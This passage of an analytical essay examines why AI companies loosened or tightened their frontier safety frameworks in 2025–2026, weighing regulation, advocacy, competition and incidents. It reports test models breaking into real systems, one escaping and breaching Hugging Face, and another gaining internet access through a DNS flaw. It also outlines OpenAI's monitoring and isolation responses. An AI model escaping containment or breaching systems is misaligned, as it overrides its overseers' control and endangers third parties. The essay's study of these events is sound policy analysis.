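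They also listed promises that Anthropic could easily have made but did not, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. Advocates would have had good reason to include promises like these if they had simply been replacing one tool with a better one.

### Fear of a law and hope for one

Anthropic's complaint about the political climate supports the regulatory explanation less than it appears to. Under pre-emption theory, a company restrains itself because it fears a law, but Anthropic claims that it did so partly because it hoped governments would eventually hold its competitors to similar rules.

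A company that feared regulation and one that wanted it might both loosen their safety policies once regulation became unlikely. Afterward, the company that wanted regulation would probably keep asking for it, but the other would have little reason to.

Anthropic's record since February is mixed. Williams and Freund wrote that by its own logic the company should push harder for regulation, but that its efforts seemed to lag behind. In the fall, a bill Anthropic had drafted for Congress leaked. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law while making it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin also criticized the company for ending its unilateral pause commitment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing sacrifices the company had made,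 including its support for SB 53, its strict biology filters and its delay of the Mythos model.

On November 30, Amodei called for a much stronger law. Under his proposal, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. This fits the account based on hope better. But Democrats had won both houses of Congress four weeks earlier, so Anthropic might have expected a law anyway and wanted to help write it.

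### The thirteen-month delay

Anthropic kept its pause commitment through the spring of 2025, when the threat of federal legislation was low and state and European rules were unfinished. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards under the same policy and did not end the commitment until after SB 53 had taken effect. If fear of federal legislation had sustained the commitment, Anthropic should have dropped it that spring.

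Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a month after the revocation, and the work took a year. This timing fits the regulatory explanation. But he had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, which explains the starting date equally well.

Anthropic may have dropped its pause promise in 2026 because it had come closer to having to keep it. Suppose a pause would cost the company 100, and the promise's protection from regulation was worth 20 before the 2024 election and 10 afterward. If there was a 5 percent chance in early 2025 that the promise would force a pause, its expected cost was 5, so it was still worth keeping. If the chance had risen to 50 percent by 2026, the expected cost was 50, and Anthropic would have dropped the promise even if the protection had still been worth 20.

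These numbers are invented, but Karnofsky's account supports the reasoning. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required protections in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down to a similar degree. The regulatory explanation is therefore consistent with the delay, but only if Anthropic ended the commitment when it did because it had become harder to keep, not because pressure had fallen.

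The advocacy explanation fits the delay better, because an advocate who changes his mind needs time to persuade colleagues and draft a replacement. Karnofsky wishes the process had gone much faster. The explanation fits the outcome less well, because it predicts that demanding clauses survive without legal pressure, and Anthropic dropped the most demanding one.

Supporters of the advocacy explanation can appeal to a change of mind, and advocates had already published at least part of the new view. METR's 2023 proposal and Karnofsky's 2024 primer both included competitor clauses. But version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy sets weaker conditions than METR did. Anthropic must acknowledge significant risks and describe its efforts to get regulation, but it doesn't have to exhaust other options before continuing.

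### How much the stated reasons prove

Anthropic's reasons are more credible where it had recorded them before the revision. The problem of ambiguous thresholds was on record by May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous. The difficulty of stopping state-backed thieves was also well known. Karnofsky writes that in 2023 he already thought stopping them was unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon, but considered it useful to start from a consensus that it was desirable.

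These reasons are probably sincere, but they don't explain the timing well. The political climate had been unfavorable for more than a year, and the security problem was older than that. But by February 2026, Anthropic's models had come closer to the thresholds.

Reasons that embarrass the company also deserve more weight than flattering ones. Karnofsky's admission that there was pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments is embarrassing, but it also supports the case for the looser policy he wanted. He is married to Anthropic's president, and a long pause would have been very expensive for the company. He and Anthropic disagree about how much the political climate mattered, and he notes that people involved give different accounts of what changed.

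Anthropic's behavior after the revision is better evidence than its explanations. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while it improved its security and alignment work, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

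With competitors that close, Anthropic probably had no lead that obliged it to wait, so it appears to have delayed voluntarily. This supports the view that its leaders still wanted what the pause commitment was meant to achieve. But regulation could also explain the delay, since Congress had just changed hands and federal investigators were already looking at the industry. The delay also came shortly after Anthropic's stock market listing, and the share price was up 8 percent, according to HuffPost Greece's article *Anthropic*, so caution may have cost the company less than Karnofsky had feared. But a six-week delay, which Anthropic can extend or end as it likes, is far shorter than the pause of perhaps several years that he thought the old policy would have required.

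## Competition, stronger models and incidents as other causes

Comparing frameworks from before and after government pressure fell is a fair test of that pressure's effect only if nothing else changed. But Anthropic gave up its pause commitment when its competitors were close behind and its models were nearing the next thresholds. Either circumstance could have changed the other developers' frameworks too, regardless of who was president. A third possible cause is the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, in which their models broke into real systems during tests.

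### Competition and OpenAI's "marginal risk" clause

If competition drives the revisions, companies should loosen their rules as rivals catch up, regardless of what governments are doing or who runs the safety teams. They should also cite their rivals' conduct as a reason. The record partly fits this explanation. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors in October 2024, before the US election. Google DeepMind reserved the right to adjust its recommended security levels in February 2025, and OpenAI added a competitor clause in April.

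The timing of the 2025 revisions can't show whether competition or politics caused them. On January 20, the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 and that anyone could download. Companies that revised their frameworks that spring did so soon after both events.

OpenAI's clause covers what it calls "marginal risk," the risk its own model adds to what other companies' models have already created. If another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the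 other company's, and share information to support that claim.

Suppose a rival released a model that could teach novices to make a known pathogen and had no filters. OpenAI could argue that relaxing its own filters would add little danger, because a terrorist could already use the rival's model. The duty to stay more protective than the rival would hardly limit OpenAI, since almost any filter is better than none. The more careless the rival, the easier the conditions are to meet. They do prevent OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than the rival's, so if every company copied the clause, the least careful developer could lead the others to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level but no further.

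This is stricter than quietly matching a competitor, because OpenAI has to announce what it is doing, but looser than METR's 2023 proposal, which treated such a clause as a last resort. OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are adequate, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and it has no specific duty to disclose how much that mattered. OpenAI described only the formal clause in its announcement of version 2. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have announced any use of the clause.

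Some people close to the industry think competition explains most of the loosening. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead." She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in 2024 that even a company that starts out caring about safety has to act like a profit maximizer, because investors and suppliers of computing power won't fund commitments that reduce their returns.

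But competitive pressure to loosen rules doesn't easily explain why OpenAI paused some of its most important training in the summer of 2026, when it had just lost its lead in revenue. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI's annual revenue had reportedly risen from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August, while Anthropic's had gone from $9 billion to $47 billion by May. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pauses had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want common safety standards so that careful developers don't fall behind. Competition may therefore lead a company to seek rules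 for everyone as well as to weaken its own.

### Loosening just before a threshold applies

If promises become harder to keep as models approach a threshold, as Anthropic's pause commitment did, most loosening should occur shortly before models reach a threshold and affect the rules attached to it. Rules about distant dangers might even become stricter, since they don't yet restrict what a company does. Neither main explanation predicts this pattern, because a change in Washington affects near and distant thresholds alike, and safety staff can be expected to defend a rule hardest when it is about to apply.

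OpenAI's rules on biology fit the pattern. METR quotes the company's finding that, without safeguards, models like deep research, a research tool it released in early 2025, were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats." Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dropped the Medium limit that would have applied to such a model at release. Anthropic likewise narrowed its insider standard eight days before the standard first applied.

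Some of the rules that became stricter do too. OpenAI made it easier for a model to count as Critical in cyberattacks ten months before it rated any model even High in that category. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs. The threshold placed no immediate burden on the company, and a year later Anthropic planned weaker safeguards for such models.

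Other changes don't fit the explanation that developers changed their rules only to avoid requirements that would soon apply. OpenAI raised its threshold for Critical self-improvement and stopped tracking self-replication and nuclear weapons, without suggesting that its models were close to any of these thresholds. If avoiding imminent requirements had been its only aim, it could have left those rules alone.

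A company can also avoid a rule by interpreting it narrowly when a model reaches the rule's threshold. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for cyber capabilities. Version 2 of its safety framework requires safeguards against misalignment before a company-wide rollout of such a model. Gallagher reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded the wording was clear. The text supports them, because it mentions long-range autonomy only when it describes the risk, not when it lists the safeguards.

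Google had a similar dispute that month over an update to its Deep Think mode. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google told Gallagher's group that its evaluations of the earlier model also applied to the update, then added that it had run others.

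The hardest case for this account came in August 2026, when OpenAI's promise to halt development of Critical models was about to apply for the first time. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused all Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organizations test the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on September 1.

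OpenAI did not halt everything, since some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements. It also largely controls how long a halt lasts, because it specifies the safeguards that end one. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that by November OpenAI was selling another model with a Critical rating, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. Even so, OpenAI slowed its work and tightened its security when it reached the threshold, whereas the theory predicts that it would loosen its rules beforehand.

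OpenAI may still loosen them afterward. It had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but version 2 was still in force when one did. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices."

### The incidents of summer 2026

If incidents drive the revisions, a company should tighten the safeguard that failed within weeks of the failure, and should do more than rivals that had no such failure. OpenAI's response to the July breach of Hugging Face fits this closely. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, Constantin reports, it had underestimated what the model could do. By mid-August it required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model.

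According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring uses automated classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, roughly every word. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

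OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its models. After the breach, it stopped all work in its research clusters that let models execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

On September 20, a model in training got limited internet access despite the new isolation, through a flaw in OpenAI's configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also built a system that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. By November, OpenAI had decided to train frontier models without live internet access and to require a safety review before a model moves from research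 to staff use, and another before release.

These measures are probably more burdensome for OpenAI than anything it added in version 2, but it described them in a series of posts rather than in a new version of the Preparedness Framework. In August it wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework." A researcher who compared only the numbered versions would find that OpenAI had tightened nothing in 2026. OpenAI could also abandon a practice described in a post more quietly than it could delete a clause from its framework.

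OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the breach and the evidence that Astra might be Critical as reasons for the changes. The two were separate, since Astra had no part in the breach. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said it was tightening its standards more broadly as its models grew more capable. The rules help separate the two causes, since monitoring research models closes the gap that the breach exposed, while the strictest security controls apply to Astra and other work on cyber capabilities.

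Law may have contributed as well, but neither SB 53 nor the EU Code required OpenAI to stop training for weeks.

Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, but it does not appear to have amended its Responsible Scaling Policy in response. The latest version dates from July 8. One reason may be that version 3 leaves most safeguards to separate plans and reports, so the company can change its practices without changing the policy. If so, incidents may affect what developers do much more than what their frameworks require.

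No comparable incident is known to have preceded the spring 2025 revisions, so incidents complicate the evidence from 2026 but not the earlier comparison.

### Companies that adopted frameworks after the revocation

Competition and stronger models give companies reasons to loosen a framework, but they don't explain why seven companies published their first one in early 2025, just after Trump revoked the executive order. The seven were Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the Canadian developer Cohere and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Two other companies on METR's list, the coding startup Magic and the South Korean internet company Naver, had published theirs in 2024.

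Most of the seven had weaker ties to safety advocates than Anthropic did. xAI is a partial exception because one of its advisers, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The table shows which of three demanding elements METR found in each framework.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
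| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

The companies most likely published when they did because of the Seoul pledge to release a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. All seven had signed it, NVIDIA after the Seoul summit. This counts against a regulatory explanation that credits only the US government, since the companies had little to fear from it when they published. It also counts against the idea that a company needs influential safety advocates on its staff before it will adopt a framework.

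A broader regulatory explanation is consistent with the seven, because governments had brokered the pledge. But eight of the twenty signatories broke it without any obvious penalty, so the companies that published probably had other reasons too. By then, having a framework may have become normal for a large developer, as Anthropic had hoped when it spoke of a race to the top.

Publishing a framework also required little of a company. xAI's first version, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and Gallagher notes that the fuller one appeared in August, six months late. That version barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. The seven companies are good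 evidence that frameworks spread without federal pressure or strong advocates, but much weaker evidence that demanding rules spread under the same conditions.

### Changes in OpenAI's safety leadership

The advocacy explanation predicts that a company will loosen its framework after losing influential safety staff. At OpenAI, the two events came close together. About three weeks before the company published version 2 of its framework, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of the Preparedness team and became an intern on a healthcare team, according to the newsletter Obsolete. His predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, had moved to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. A former senior employee told the newsletter that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power.

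This is weak evidence that the departures caused the loosening. An OpenAI spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework, so he may have agreed with the changes. OpenAI had also moved decisions about safeguards to its Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years. Candela's departure therefore did not necessarily leave safety staff with less influence.

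Departures were also so frequent that almost any revision would have followed one. Besides the two Superalignment leaders, who left in May 2024, and Mądry, OpenAI lost the alignment lead John Schulman in August, the policy adviser Miles Brundage in October and the safety lead Lilian Weng in November. If OpenAI had published version 2 at any time between May 2024 and April 2025, a senior safety figure would have left or changed jobs within the previous five months.

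Events in 2026 suggest otherwise. In February, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team in July and that several senior people had left, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke. OpenAI denied dissolving the team and told ETV Bharat that its research leaders for each danger reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) treats the matter as disputed. If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI tightened its practices within weeks of weakening its safety organization, which suggests that the breach and Astra mattered more than the staff changes.

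### How far the revisions shift the odds

Some invented probabilities illustrate how far three observations from 2025 should shift someone who starts with even odds. OpenAI loosened its framework, Google DeepMind tightened its own, and Anthropic kept its pause commitment through the end of the year.

| Observation | Regulatory explanation, federal pressure only | Regulatory explanation, EU and state law included | Advocacy explanation |
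|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI loosens | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Google DeepMind tightens | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Anthropic keeps its promise | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All three, multiplied | 0.054 | 0.108 | 0.108 |

If only federal pressure counts, OpenAI's loosening is twice as likely under the regulatory explanation, and each of the other two observations is twice as likely under the advocacy explanation. Together, the three observations are twice as likely under the advocacy explanation, which moves even odds to 2 to 1 in its favor, a probability of about 67 percent.

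If European and state law count too, companies had a reason to keep or tighten their rules in 2025 even though the federal government had lost interest in regulation. The figures for regulation then match those for advocacy, and the odds return to even. If the two versions of the regulatory explanation are equally likely, the average of their products is 0.081, and the odds are 4 to 3 for advocacy.

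There is some evidence that other governments mattered. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lists "relevant legal and policy mandates" among the things the company considers when deciding which dangers to track, and in May 2026 it published its compliance document. But that phrase doesn't name a government, and the document came a year after the revision.

The multiplication is valid only if the companies' choices are independent of each other under a given explanation. A shared cause such as competition breaks that assumption. Suppose Google DeepMind and Anthropic both decided according to how close their rivals were, so that they would always have held firm together or loosened together. Their two decisions then count as one observation, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the federal version and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for advocacy, so the 2 to 1 advantage disappears.

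Competition can also move the odds toward advocacy. If rivals would have led OpenAI to loosen its framework with probability 0.6 under either explanation, the loosening favors neither, and the other two observations favor advocacy by 4 to 1 (0.36 against 0.09).

Promises becoming harder to keep matters in a similar way. The pause commitment was still easy to keep in early 2025, so Anthropic might well have kept it under either explanation. Entering 0.6 for Anthropic in both columns gives 0.108 for both the federal version and the advocacy explanation, which makes the odds even again.

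If European and state law count, none of these adjustments changes the result, provided the shared cause works the same way under both explanations. Each observation is then equally probable under both, so the odds stay even however the observations depend on one another.
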